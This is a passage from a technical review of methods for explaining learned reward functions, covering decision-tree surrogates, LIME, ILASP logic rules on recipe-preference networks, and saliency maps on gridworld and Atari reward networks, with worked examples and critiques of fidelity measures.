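The learned reward has four equally likely values, 4, 0, −2 and −2, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 6. A question about $a$ separates 4 and 0, whose variance is 4, from −2 and −2, whose variance is 0, so its credit is $6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 4$. A question about $b$ separates 4 and −2, whose variance is 9, from 0 and −2, whose variance is 1, so its credit is $6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 1$. The algorithm therefore begins with $a$. Where $a$ is −1, the reward is always −2, so no further question is necessary there. Where $a$ is +1, a question about $b$ separates 4 from 0 and has a credit of 2. The resulting tree has three leaves and reproduces the reward exactly. The importance of $a$ is 4/6, or 0.67, and that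 of $b$ is 2/6, or 0.33.

These scores depend on the order of the splits. A tree that split on $b$ first could reproduce the reward just as exactly, but the importance would be 0.83 for $a$ and 0.17 for $b$. The interaction $ab$ accounts for one of the six units of variance, and that unit is counted toward the importance of whichever feature comes later in the tree.

A strong interaction can also cause the fitting algorithm to fail. Suppose again that the reward is 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. No single question reduces the variance, so an algorithm that requires an immediate improvement stops with one leaf and gives both features an importance of 0. On Binaryworld, the best first question about a cell's colour removes only 0.6% of the variance. So a feature with low Gini importance may still matter a lot in combination with others.

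### Comparing the global and local rankings

In the two-feature example, the local effect of $a$ is its coefficient, $2 + b$, and the local effect of $b$ is $1 + a$. LIME's weights are close to these values when its kernel is narrow.

| $a$ | $b$ | Reward | Local effect of $a$ | Local effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

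In three of the four states, $a$ has the larger effect, as in the global ranking. The order reverses at $a = +1$, $b = -1$. Flipping $b$ there would raise the reward from 0 to 4, while flipping $a$ would lower it from 0 to −2. (Each change is twice the effect in the table, because a flip moves the feature by two units.)

The tree matches the reward at every state and the local effects are correct, so in this state the agreement criterion would penalize an exact surrogate. Reducing the tree to a ranking discards information about what each flip would do, which a reader could work out from the leaves. Averaging the local effects would also hide the reversal, since the averages over the four states are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the same order as the global importances.

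The width of LIME's kernel can turn this disagreement into agreement. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ equally often. It gives the unchanged state a weight of 1, a copy with one flip a weight of $q$, and the copy with both flips a weight of $q^2$, as the usual kernel does with ordinary Euclidean distance. Its weights at $a = +1$, $b = -1$ are then

$$w_a = 2 - m, \qquad w_b = 1 + m, \qquad m = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

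With $q = 0.02$, the weights are 1.04 for $a$ and 1.96 for $b$, close to the true local effects. With $q = 0.37$, they are 1.54 and 1.46, so LIME ranks $a$ first, as the tree does. The order changes at $q = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The reward is the same in both cases. A wide enough kernel makes LIME's explanation nearly global, so agreement with a global ranking is then unsurprising. An inspector who relies on agreement should therefore fix the kernel width in advance or report the result for several widths.

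When there are more features, the inspector needs a number for how well two rankings match. A common choice is Spearman's rank correlation. For $k$ features without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With only two features, no other value is possible, so the example gives 1 in three states and −1 in the remaining one. With four features, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

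This measure gives disagreement about irrelevant features the same weight as disagreement about important ones. The twelve-colour Objectworld has 24 distances, of which only two affect the reward. Suppose the tree and LIME both rank those two first, in the same order, and noise puts the other 22 in random order. The correlation would average only 0.23. If they instead ranked the two relevant distances in opposite orders but agreed on the other 22, it would be 0.999. Comparing only the top few features would avoid most of this problem.

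A ranking by importance also omits the direction of each effect. Gini importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises the reward, lowers it, or does either depending on the state. An inspector could therefore find that two rankings match perfectly and still not know what earns a high reward.

### An error that both rankings miss

Agreement is a weaker safeguard still when an error affects only a few states. Consider another made-up reward. Most of it is sound and has a variance of 1, but a random 0.1% of states carry a spurious bonus of 5. Suppose a surrogate matches the sound part exactly and misses the bonus. The bonus adds $25 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.025, to the variance of the reward, and the surrogate's average squared error is also about 0.025. Its fidelity is therefore

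$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{0.025}{1.025} \approx 0.976$$

Most people would consider this an excellent imitation.

Whether the rankings would reveal the bonus depends on what triggers it. If a single on/off feature triggers it, a complete tree would give that feature only about 2.4% of the total importance, which might put it near the bottom of the ranking. LIME could rank it first, because switching it on changes the reward by 5 from any ordinary state. The rankings would then disagree, which would lead the inspector to the error.

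But suppose the bonus requires ten on/off features to be on at once, each of which is on half the time. This happens in one state out of 1,024, again about 0.1%. A first split on one of these features would remove roughly 0.002% of the variance, so the fitting algorithm would gain almost nothing by choosing it. With a narrow kernel, LIME would show an effect only at states where at least nine of the ten features are already on, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 combinations. If the inspector ran LIME on 20 random states, there would be about a 19% chance of including at least one such state. Most likely, the tree and LIME would agree on how the sound part of the reward works, and the inspector would accept an explanation that omits the bonus.

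An agent that maximises the reward is much more likely to find a bonus state. Suppose the sound part follows a bell curve with mean 0, and a simple agent draws some states at random and chooses the one with the highest reward. A typical bonus state scores 5, and fewer than one in three million ordinary states score that high. The chance of drawing at least one bonus state is about 10% among 100 random states, 63% among 1,000 and 99% among 5,000. If the agent draws 1,000 states and chooses the only bonus state among them, the average true reward is close to 0. Choosing on the sound part alone would have given about 3.2.

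Training by reinforcement learning has the same effect, because it makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a trained agent spends half its time in bonus states, the surrogate's R² on the states it visits is about −0.72, compared with 0.976 in the original measurement, even though neither the reward nor the surrogate has changed. Fidelity on randomly chosen states is a poor guide to fidelity on the few states with unusually high rewards, and optimisation moves the agent towards those states. Michaud and colleagues describe how one of their own learned rewards could fail in this way. If the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

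### Can a simplified model reveal failures?

Michaud and colleagues object to Russell and Santos's general approach because a reward function "may harbor failure modes that are not captured in a simplified model". They apply their methods directly to the learned reward instead. Missing failure modes is a serious problem for someone checking safety, and a surrogate is likely to miss rare mistakes in the reward because it leaves out whatever it cannot represent simply. Jenner and Gleave add that a simple fitted model will usually not be equivalent to the original reward, so the two may favour different behaviour. They would instead look for a simpler reward that provably ranks policies in the same order.

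One reply is to use the surrogate as a search tool and examine the states where it differs most from the original. In the example, the error is about 5 at every bonus state and almost 0 elsewhere, so a list of the largest errors would make the failure obvious even though it hardly affects R². This works only if the sample includes a bonus state, which a random sample of 3,000 states would do about 95% of the time. The search just requires querying the reward function, which usually takes little compute. But a real tree would also make many ordinary errors, and an inspector would have to separate the dangerous errors from the rest.

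Another remedy is to train an agent on the learned reward, collect the states it visits, and measure the surrogate's fidelity there. This tests the surrogate on the states that optimising the reward leads to. But Jenner and Gleave point out that training an agent can take a lot of compute in complex environments. A poorly trained agent may also fail to reach states that a better one would exploit.

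One could also use the tree as the reward and train the agent on it. The inspector would then be reading the same function that the agent maximises, and any bonus in the original network would no longer matter. However, the tree may be a worse reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* warns that interpretable representations of this kind can reduce performance, and gives this as a reason for explaining the learned reward without changing it.

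Applying a method directly to the original reward doesn't remove the search problem either. In the ten-feature example, LIME queried the original reward and still found nothing at most states. A method that explains one state at a time can reveal the bonus only if someone gives it a suitable state. Direct methods still have an important advantage at a bonus state, where they can reveal the error, while a surrogate that omits the bonus will look sound. It therefore seems reasonable to use a tree for an overview and to decide where to look, and to query the original reward before concluding that it is safe.

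Some of a surrogate's errors will be harmless. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods detect changes in reward that may not stop a policy from succeeding, and relate this to potential shaping. Similarly, a tree might have a low R² because it fails to reproduce a complicated shaping term, yet still identify the goal correctly. R², whether high or low, doesn't establish whether the surrogate would lead an agent to behave as the original reward does.

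### Matching the network and predicting the target

The comparisons so far measure how well a surrogate matches the learned function, which is separate from how well that function matches the task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that the two can differ widely. It defines the linearity score of a network, $\lambda(f)$, as the R² of the network's best linear surrogate. The score describes the network and not the data, since a network can learn a nearly linear function from data with a nonlinear pattern, or the reverse. The paper's experiments use ordinary prediction tasks, but the score applies equally well to a network that outputs rewards. The two-feature reward above would score 0.83.

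As a first check, Eshbaugh trained a network on data from the curve $x\sin(x)$, with a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, while a linear surrogate had an R² of about −0.01 against both the network and the data. This is what one would expect, because the curve is symmetric about zero, like the parabola discussed earlier. (The best line cannot score below 0 on the data used to fit it, but it can score slightly below 0 on other data.)

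The result on a dataset of medical insurance costs is more surprising. The network predicted the actual costs with an R² of 0.87, and a plain linear model fitted to the same task reached 0.78. The linear surrogate matched the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92, yet it predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over the plain linear model lies in parts of its function that the surrogate does not capture. This is plausible because the surrogate leaves 8% of the variance in the network's output unexplained, and the network explains 9 percentage points more of the variance in costs than the plain linear model does.

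That does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model, since both are linear. If both were exact least-squares fits on the same data, the difference between them would be the linear trend in the network's errors. This trend would have to account for 11% of the variance in costs, although the network's errors amount to only 13% in total. It would be odd for a trained network to leave such a large, simple trend uncorrected, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the models were fitted or tested. The example is good evidence that a surrogate can match a network well and still predict the target badly, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a linear surrogate usually loses.

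Eshbaugh also tested what happens when the inputs change. A network learned to predict Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, and Eshbaugh then compared it with a linear surrogate on three groups:

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

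The errors are root-mean-square differences from the actual prices. The surrogate matched the network much less closely in the lowest group than on the middle incomes, so the fidelity measured on the middle incomes would have been misleading for the lowest group. In the highest group, the surrogate's fidelity was unchanged, but the network had become so inaccurate that the surrogate predicted prices better.

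A surrogate that predicts more accurately than the network is useful to someone predicting house prices, but it would worry someone inspecting a learned reward. The network corresponds to the learned reward, and an agent may exploit the network's mistakes, so a surrogate that smooths them out would make the reward look safer than it is.

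## Logic rules as global and as local explanations of learned preferences

When a decision tree and LIME disagree about a learned reward, the cause may be their difference in scope or the difference between trees and linear models. Fossemò and colleagues remove the difference in form by using short lists of logic rules for both global and local explanations. They explain neural networks that predict which of two recipes a person would prefer.

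### How a program learns rules

Ordinary logic programming is deductive and computes what follows from rules and facts. *XAI-LAW* (2026) explains that inductive logic programming works in the other direction, from examples to rules. The user supplies examples, background knowledge and a hypothesis space, which is the set of candidate rules. The program searches that space for rules that account for the examples.

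The program in this experiment is ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe. Its examples can be comparisons, such as "recipe A ranks above recipe B", and each one carries a penalty for getting it wrong. ILASP looks for the rule set $H$ with the lowest score:

$$S(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e \,\text{wrong under}\, H} \text{penalty}(e)$$

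The length is the number of conditions in the rules. If every penalty is 1, a rule with one condition improves the score only if it corrects at least two more comparisons than it makes incorrect.

ILASP expresses preferences as weak constraints, which penalize an outcome rather than forbid it as a hard constraint would. The item with the lower penalty ranks higher, and a negative penalty works as a bonus. Each weak constraint also has a priority level, and penalties at the same level add up. Law, Russo and Broda (2015) specify in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* that the highest level comes first, so lower levels matter only when the higher ones are tied.

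Fossemò and colleagues give this example of a learned global rule set:

| Priority | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `:~ value(dairies,V1), category(3).[V1@5,V1]` | In a first course, each unit of dairy costs 1 |
| 4 | `:~ value(stewing,V1).[V1@4,V1]` | Each unit of stewing costs 1 |
| 3 | `:~ value(difficulty,V1).[-V1@3,V1]` | Each unit of difficulty earns 1 |
| 2 | `:~ value(meat,V1).[-V1@2,V1]` | Each unit of meat earns 1 |
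| 1 | `:~ value(vegetables,V1).[-V1@1,V1]` | Each unit of vegetables earns 1 |

The first priority is to avoid dairy in first courses. If that doesn't settle the matter, the preferred dish is the one with less stewing, then the more difficult one, then the one with more meat, and finally the one with more vegetables. Because of this order, a first course with a little cheese loses to every second course, however much cheese the second course contains, and no amount of meat in the first course can make up for it.

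The same ranking can be written as a reward function. If each feature takes whole values from 0 to 9, one version is

$$R = -10000\,Fd - 1000\,s + 100\,h + 10\,m + v$$

where $F$ is 1 for a first course and 0 otherwise, and $d$, $s$, $h$, $m$ and $v$ are the amounts of dairy, stewing, difficulty, meat and vegetables. Each weight is large enough to outweigh everything below it. The reward is linear except for the interaction between dairy and first courses.

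### The recipes, the people and the networks

The data cover 100 popular recipes from the Italian website GialloZafferano. Each recipe has a category, a cost, a difficulty, a preparation time, and scores for the importance of each class of ingredient and each cooking method. The 277 ingredients are grouped into 36 classes, which are grouped into 12 broader groups such as pasta or seafood.

*Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which 54 people each ranked 21 recipes. The survey software could sort only ten items at a time, so each person ranked three overlapping lists. An algorithm turned the lists into 210 comparisons per person, partly by inferring that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It marked a pair as uncertain when the lists contradicted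 each other or no chain of comparisons connected the two recipes, which happened for about 17% of pairs.

The researchers trained a separate network for each person. It takes two recipes and outputs "first", "second" or "uncertain". Each recipe is represented by 17 components from principal component analysis (PCA), which are weighted sums of the original features, ordered from most to least variation captured. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. Accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 82.7%. The explanations cover the ten most accurate networks.

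These networks differ slightly from reward functions because they take two recipes together as input, so they could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward function cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each recipe a single number. A rule set cannot reproduce the cycle either, because it ranks recipes by the cost it assigns to each.

### Sampling for the two scopes

For a global explanation, the researchers draw 45, 105 or 190 random pairs of recipes, label them with the network's answers, and give them to ILASP. They test the rules on 105 other pairs. ILASP uses the 12 broad ingredient groups instead of the 36 classes, which leaves at most 24 features per recipe. It may return up to five rules.

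For local explanations, they draw 100 pairs to explain. They make 45, 105 or 190 altered copies of each pair by adding random Gaussian noise to the features of both recipes, and again label the copies with the network. The standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, sets the size of the neighbourhood. They try values from 1, the normal spread of a feature across recipes, down to 0.001. ILASP learns rules from the copies, and they test only whether these rules give the network's answer on the original pair.

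The researchers wanted copies close to the original to count most, but the penalty given in the paper for misjudging a copy equals the copy's distance from the original. Taken literally, this makes distant copies count more, the opposite of what LIME does.

### Fidelity, length and time

With 105 training pairs and the smaller of two reduced feature sets, the results were:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Average number of rules | Time |
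|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 73.7% | 4.9 | 971 s for all pairs |
| Local, $\sigma = 1$ | 65.8% | 2.6 | 960 s per pair |
| Local, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 86.1% | 1.4 | 192 s per pair |
| Local, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 96.8% | 1.1 | 4 s per pair |
| Local, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 98.1% | 1.0 | 4 s per pair |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, fidelity rises and the number of rules falls. At $\sigma = 1$ the copies are no longer close to the original, and the local rules do worse than a single global set. The researchers prefer $\sigma = 0.1$ as a compromise. At that width, five local explanations take about as long as one global explanation.

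Global fidelity of about 70% is less impressive than it looks. The rules predict a tie only if two recipes have equal costs at every level, so they are bad at reproducing "uncertain". The paper also reports recall, apparently the share of each answer that the rules reproduce, averaged over the three answers. Global recall was between 35% and 49%, and rules that ignored the recipes would average 33%. Missed ties alone cannot explain such low recall. If 17% of the network's answers were ties and the other two answers were equally common, rules with 70% fidelity that missed every tie would still have 56% recall. The networks probably gave one answer much more often than the others, and a surrogate that always gave that answer would also have respectable fidelity.

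ILASP did better when it learned from people's own comparisons. With the same reduced features, it predicted their held-out choices with 77.5% accuracy, though it took about 43 hours. It may have done worse on the global tests because they included many recipes the person had never ranked, and the network's answers on those may follow no simple pattern.

More training pairs did not reliably improve global fidelity. Without feature reduction, it was 66.6% with 45 pairs, 71.6% with 105 and 65.0% with 190. The researchers found that the 190 pairs happened to resemble the network's training data less. Running time rose from 72 seconds to more than six hours.

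### What happens as features are added

The researchers used PCA in two ways to save time. The indirect method keeps only the original features with unusually large weights in the leading components. With eight components it keeps 15 of the 48 features in the fine-grained list, and with 17 it keeps 34. With 105 training pairs, the results were:

| Features | Global fidelity | Global rules | Global time | Local fidelity, $\sigma = 0.1$ |
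|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with 8 components | 73.7% | 4.9 | 971 s | 86.1% |
| Chosen with 17 components | 71.8% | 5.0 | 2,617 s | 94.2% |
| All | 71.6% | 5.0 | 6,102 s | 79.9% |

Adding features makes the global search much slower and hardly changes its fidelity. The smallest set's two-point advantage in fidelity could easily be chance, since the global test has only 1,050 comparisons across the ten networks. The number of global rules barely changes because it is already at the limit of five. The time for local explanations increases less, from 192 seconds with the smallest set to 216 with all features, and their average number of rules rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

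Local fidelity rises and then falls as features are removed. The researchers suggest that local rules need few features, so removing minor ones helps. That would explain why both reduced sets beat the full one, but not why the larger reduced set beats the smaller one by eight points. Removing features with PCA is also risky because PCA is based on how the recipes vary, not on what the network responds to. It may therefore discard a feature that the network relies on, and no rule could then include it.

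The direct method gives ILASP the components themselves. With 105 pairs, global explanations then take 4 to 31 seconds, have a fidelity of 70% to 72%, and contain about one and a half rules. But a typical rule, from Fossemò and colleagues' 2022 experiments, amounts to "less of component 0 is better", which counts as one rule even though it can involve every feature of a recipe. The 2026 paper translates components back into features by listing those with the largest weights. The list is readable but omits some of the features the rule uses, and the reported fidelity is for rules that use the full components.

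### Coverage against fidelity

A global rule set with 74% fidelity should match the network on roughly 3,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs of these recipes. The 98% for local rules means that 98 of 100 rule sets, each made for one pair, match the network on that pair. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the neighbourhood will almost never contain another real pair, so a reader learns little from a local rule set about other pairs.

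Local rules may also give the wrong reason for a preference. Suppose a network prefers a vegetable stew to a carbonara, and still does so for every slightly altered copy of the pair. "More vegetables is better", "less pasta is better" and "more stewing is better" then all fit perfectly and are equally short. ILASP returns one of these rules, and the rule's fidelity is 100% whether or not the network uses the feature it mentions.

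The survey offers some evidence that very local rules are less meaningful. Participants rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. For every feature in a learned rule set, the researchers built a replacement rule from the person's rating, with stronger ratings getting higher priority, and measured how often the two rule sets agreed. With 105 copies per pair, agreement fell from 64% at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 58% at $\sigma = 0.001$, while fidelity rose from 86% to 98%. The networks were the same at both widths, so the drop must come from the rules. Low agreement by itself is not necessarily a fault in the explanation, because a network may have learned something other than the person's tastes.

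The local averages also leave out the 5% to 10% of pairs for which ILASP returned no rules, usually because the network had classified nearly all the copies as uncertain. The researchers considered it unclear how to test an empty rule set, but by their definition it gives every recipe the same cost and so predicts a tie, which was probably the network's prediction too. Including these pairs might therefore have raised fidelity, although an empty rule set would not explain the network's predictions.

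Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless. They also study anchors, which are local rules of the form "inputs in this range usually get this answer". An anchor's coverage is the share of all inputs that fall in the range, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the stated answer. They prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with imperfect precision gives no information about the tree's answers on any finite list of other inputs, because any set of answers to those inputs is given by some tree that has the same anchor with the same precision. The anchor becomes informative if its precision is perfect, or if the reader already knows that the tree is shallow.

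The theorem does not cover ILASP's rules, but they raise the same problem. To apply a local rule to other recipes, a reader needs a separate reason to think the network behaves simply.

### From recipes to sequential tasks

Logic rules can describe rewards that depend on a sequence of events. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use ILASP to learn reward machines, which divide a task into stages and give rules for moving between them. In one task, an agent earns 1 for fetching coffee and then going to the office. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing, so the machine includes a stage for having the coffee. ILASP learns the stages from records of events in attempts that ended in success, failure or neither. Even with unreliable sensors, agents using the learned machines did about as well as agents using handmade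 ones.

This is good evidence that the rules are expressive enough, but not that they can explain a neural reward function. ILASP learned from the task's outcomes rather than from a network's outputs, and the designers supplied the list of possible events. A reward network that takes images has no such list, and Fossemò and colleagues leave images and raw text to future work.

The best choice in a sequential task also depends on the size of rewards, which rankings omit. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 rank three outcomes the same way as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst should take the certain outcome under the first set of rewards and gamble under the second. A rule set could match every comparison between single outcomes and still not show which choice has the higher expected reward.

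## Saliency maps and hand-made inputs on gridworld and Atari rewards

Decision trees, logic rules and LIME's word lists all describe a reward using parts a person can name. A learned reward function that takes an image receives only pixels, and a rule about one pixel's brightness would explain very little. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain such networks directly because they feared that a surrogate would leave out the failures that matter. They combined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive, with hand-made inputs that test what the maps suggest. They presented the work in December 2020 at a deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

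Every experiment used a known true reward and trained a network by regression to reproduce its values on transitions recorded from an expert policy. This probably made the networks more accurate than training on noisy human choices would have, but they still learned some unintended rules.

### Two kinds of saliency map

Gradient saliency measures how fast the reward changes as each part of the input changes. For a reward that depends on a state $s$ and the next state $s'$, it is the list of derivatives

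$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'_i}$$

with one entry for every pixel $i$ of each image. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. The thermostat reward, which is 1 within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, has a derivative of zero at both 60°F and 70°F. A gradient map at either point would show the temperature as irrelevant, although the reward depends only on temperature. A network trained on this reward would have steep slopes near 68°F and 72°F, and the map would show the temperature's influence only there.

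Occlusion maps use larger changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the version that Michaud and colleagues borrowed, which was originally a tool for explaining policies. It blurs one small region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. In its simplest form, the saliency of position $p$ is

$$S_p = \big|R(x) - R(\tilde{x}_p)\big|$$

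where $\tilde{x}_p$ is a copy of the image $x$ with the area around $p$ blurred. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is. If the input consists of several successive frames, it also removes information about how the object is moving. But blurring an area of uniform colour changes nothing, so an occlusion map cannot show that the reward would change if an object appeared there. A gradient map can, because it includes the empty pixels.

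Michaud and colleagues recommend gradients when each pixel carries its own information, as in a small grid. They prefer occlusion for larger images, where an object covers many pixels and changing one may have no effect. They also tried four other attribution methods: integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input; Guided Grad-CAM, which uses the internal layers of an image network; DeepLift, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input; and Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others. They report only that these performed poorly in their setting, so it is hard to tell whether the methods or the particular networks caused the poor results.

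### From a map to a rule: CoinFlipGoal

CoinFlipGoal is a gridworld given to the network as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The environment's code looks up the goal's position in $s$ and checks whether the agent is on it in $s'$, so one would expect the learned reward to depend on both images.

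For the transitions that Michaud and colleagues plotted, the gradient maps showed far larger derivatives for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. A network that hardly uses $s$ cannot be following the code's procedure. They conjectured that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise. This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because there is only one goal block, and it disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

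The maps by themselves did not single out this rule. For example, a network could output 1 whenever the agent stands in the top left or the bottom right. This too needs only $s'$, and it would fit the training data almost as well, because an expert has little reason to visit the wrong corner. To test their conjecture, Michaud and colleagues made three transitions by hand that could never occur in CoinFlipGoal:

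| Hand-made transition | True reward | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal in the grid | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | 0 | large and negative |

The two-goal transition rules out the corner rule, which would give an output of 1. The results with no goal and with two goals match the conjecture. The result with many goals supports the conjecture's main idea, that visible goals lower the output, but doesn't fit its exact rule, which never gives an output below 0. Michaud and colleagues therefore describe the network as giving negative reward for the presence of goal blocks.

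Let $g$ be the number of goal blocks still visible in $s'$. During training $g$ was always 0 or 1, and the correct outputs were 1 and 0 respectively. The training data therefore don't determine the output for larger $g$, and the rule $1 - g$ fits them as well as the conjecture does. The first two hand-made transitions can't distinguish the two rules either, because they have $g = 0$ and $g = 1$. Only the grid with many goals can, and its result fits a rule closer to $1 - g$.

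The resulting explanation is global, since it is one rule for every grid, but the methods used to find it are local. Each gradient map describes one transition, and each hand-made input tests one case. People inferred a general rule from a few maps, and the hand-made inputs then showed where it needed correcting. Measuring fidelity would not have distinguished the true rule from the conjectured one, since the two always agree on CoinFlipGoal's own transitions.

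### A second goal changes the outputs but not the behaviour

Next, Michaud and colleagues built TwoGoals, which has a goal in each of the two corners and the same true reward. They did not retrain the reward network. Its outputs were now clearly wrong: about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative everywhere else, where the true reward is 0. (With two goals visible, $1 - g$ would give −1, so a plain count does not describe the network exactly either.)

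They then trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the true reward and on the learned one. The two kinds of agent earned almost identical true returns in both TwoGoals and CoinFlipGoal. The learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal than for anything else an agent could do there, and different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

This was partly luck. The network outputs a reward of about 1 for a grid without goals, so the goal-removing object described earlier would attract an agent. TwoGoals contains no such object, so the agent could not exploit the mistake there.

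### Breakout, Seaquest and the score display

The other experiments used two Atari games. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Seaquest, a submarine fights enemies underwater. The reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Each network received the four latest frames as 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images. Michaud and colleagues explained the networks with occlusion maps.

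In Breakout, the reward was usually most sensitive to the ball. This is reasonable, because a point is imminent only when the ball is near the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the score display, because it changes in the same frame as the reward. A network can therefore predict the reward by detecting any change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout's score changes one step after the reward, which is too late to help predict it.

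If the maps are right, hiding the score should disrupt the Seaquest reward but not the Breakout reward. Michaud and colleagues removed the score display and fed the altered frames to the same networks. The Breakout network still gave 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. This is good evidence that the Seaquest network used the score and the Breakout network ignored it, as the maps had indicated.

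Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari, since real tasks rarely display the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had already covered the score with a black patch in all seven of their Atari games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the displayed score as something that should not affect an agent, and train the network to represent a frame the same way when such details change.

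As in the gridworld, the noisy outputs did not prevent an agent from learning. These are the true returns after 10 million steps of training, with the last column added for comparison:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
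| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Among agents trained on the learned rewards, hiding the score reduced the return by 37% in Breakout, where the rewards' outputs had hardly changed, and by 24% in Seaquest, where they had changed more. In these two games, then, the larger change in output did not lead to the larger drop in return. But agents trained on the true reward also did worse with the score hidden, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, even though hiding the score doesn't alter the true reward. Either the agents themselves had been using the score, or returns vary a lot from one training run to the next. The table gives no margins of error, so it supports only the modest conclusion that a reward can lose its most salient feature and still train an agent that plays better than chance.

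### Sensitivity is not a rule

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a reward is sensitive to, but not how they affect the reward. In Breakout, a map centred on the ball would look much the same whether the network rewarded hitting bricks or missing them, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

An earlier set of reward maps illustrates the problem. Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to use neural network interpretability methods on reward functions, but *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had already included occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards in an appendix. Brown, Goo and colleagues trained the rewards on ranked demonstrations with the score hidden, and made the maps by covering small squares with the background colour instead of blurring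 them. In Seaquest, the maps highlighted nearby enemies and the submarine, which Brown, Goo and colleagues took as a sign that the networks were learning relevant features.

In two of the games, the saliency maps made the learned reward look better than it was. The map for Pong centres on the ball, with some weight on the paddles, yet the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly wins. The map for the lowest-rated frame of Hero highlights the player's character, an explosion and a wall the explosion failed to destroy, all of which matter in the game. But the agent trained on the Hero reward scored 0, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

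The two teams' maps of Breakout also differ. Brown and colleagues' maps put most of the weight on the remaining bricks, not on the ball. Their highest-rated frame has many bricks missing and their lowest-rated frame has none missing, so the reward probably measures progress through the game. Michaud and colleagues trained their network to predict the exact moment of scoring, and the ball is more useful for that. Each team's map is plausible for its own network but would be a poor guide to the other.

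Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, documented the same weakness for policies. They collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had supported with saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In their experiments on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They altered the score in four ways, such as setting it to random values. The agent performed worse by different amounts depending on the change, but the score's saliency varied over time in nearly the same way in each case. They concluded that researchers should use saliency maps to explore hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by changing the game. Michaud and colleagues did something close to this with rewards a year later.

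In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found a related gap inside two language reward models. Nadaf ranked each model's components by their calculated contribution to the score, and again by the effect of swapping their activity between a better and a worse response. The average rank correlations between the two rankings were −0.26 and −0.03.

### Changes in output and changes in behaviour

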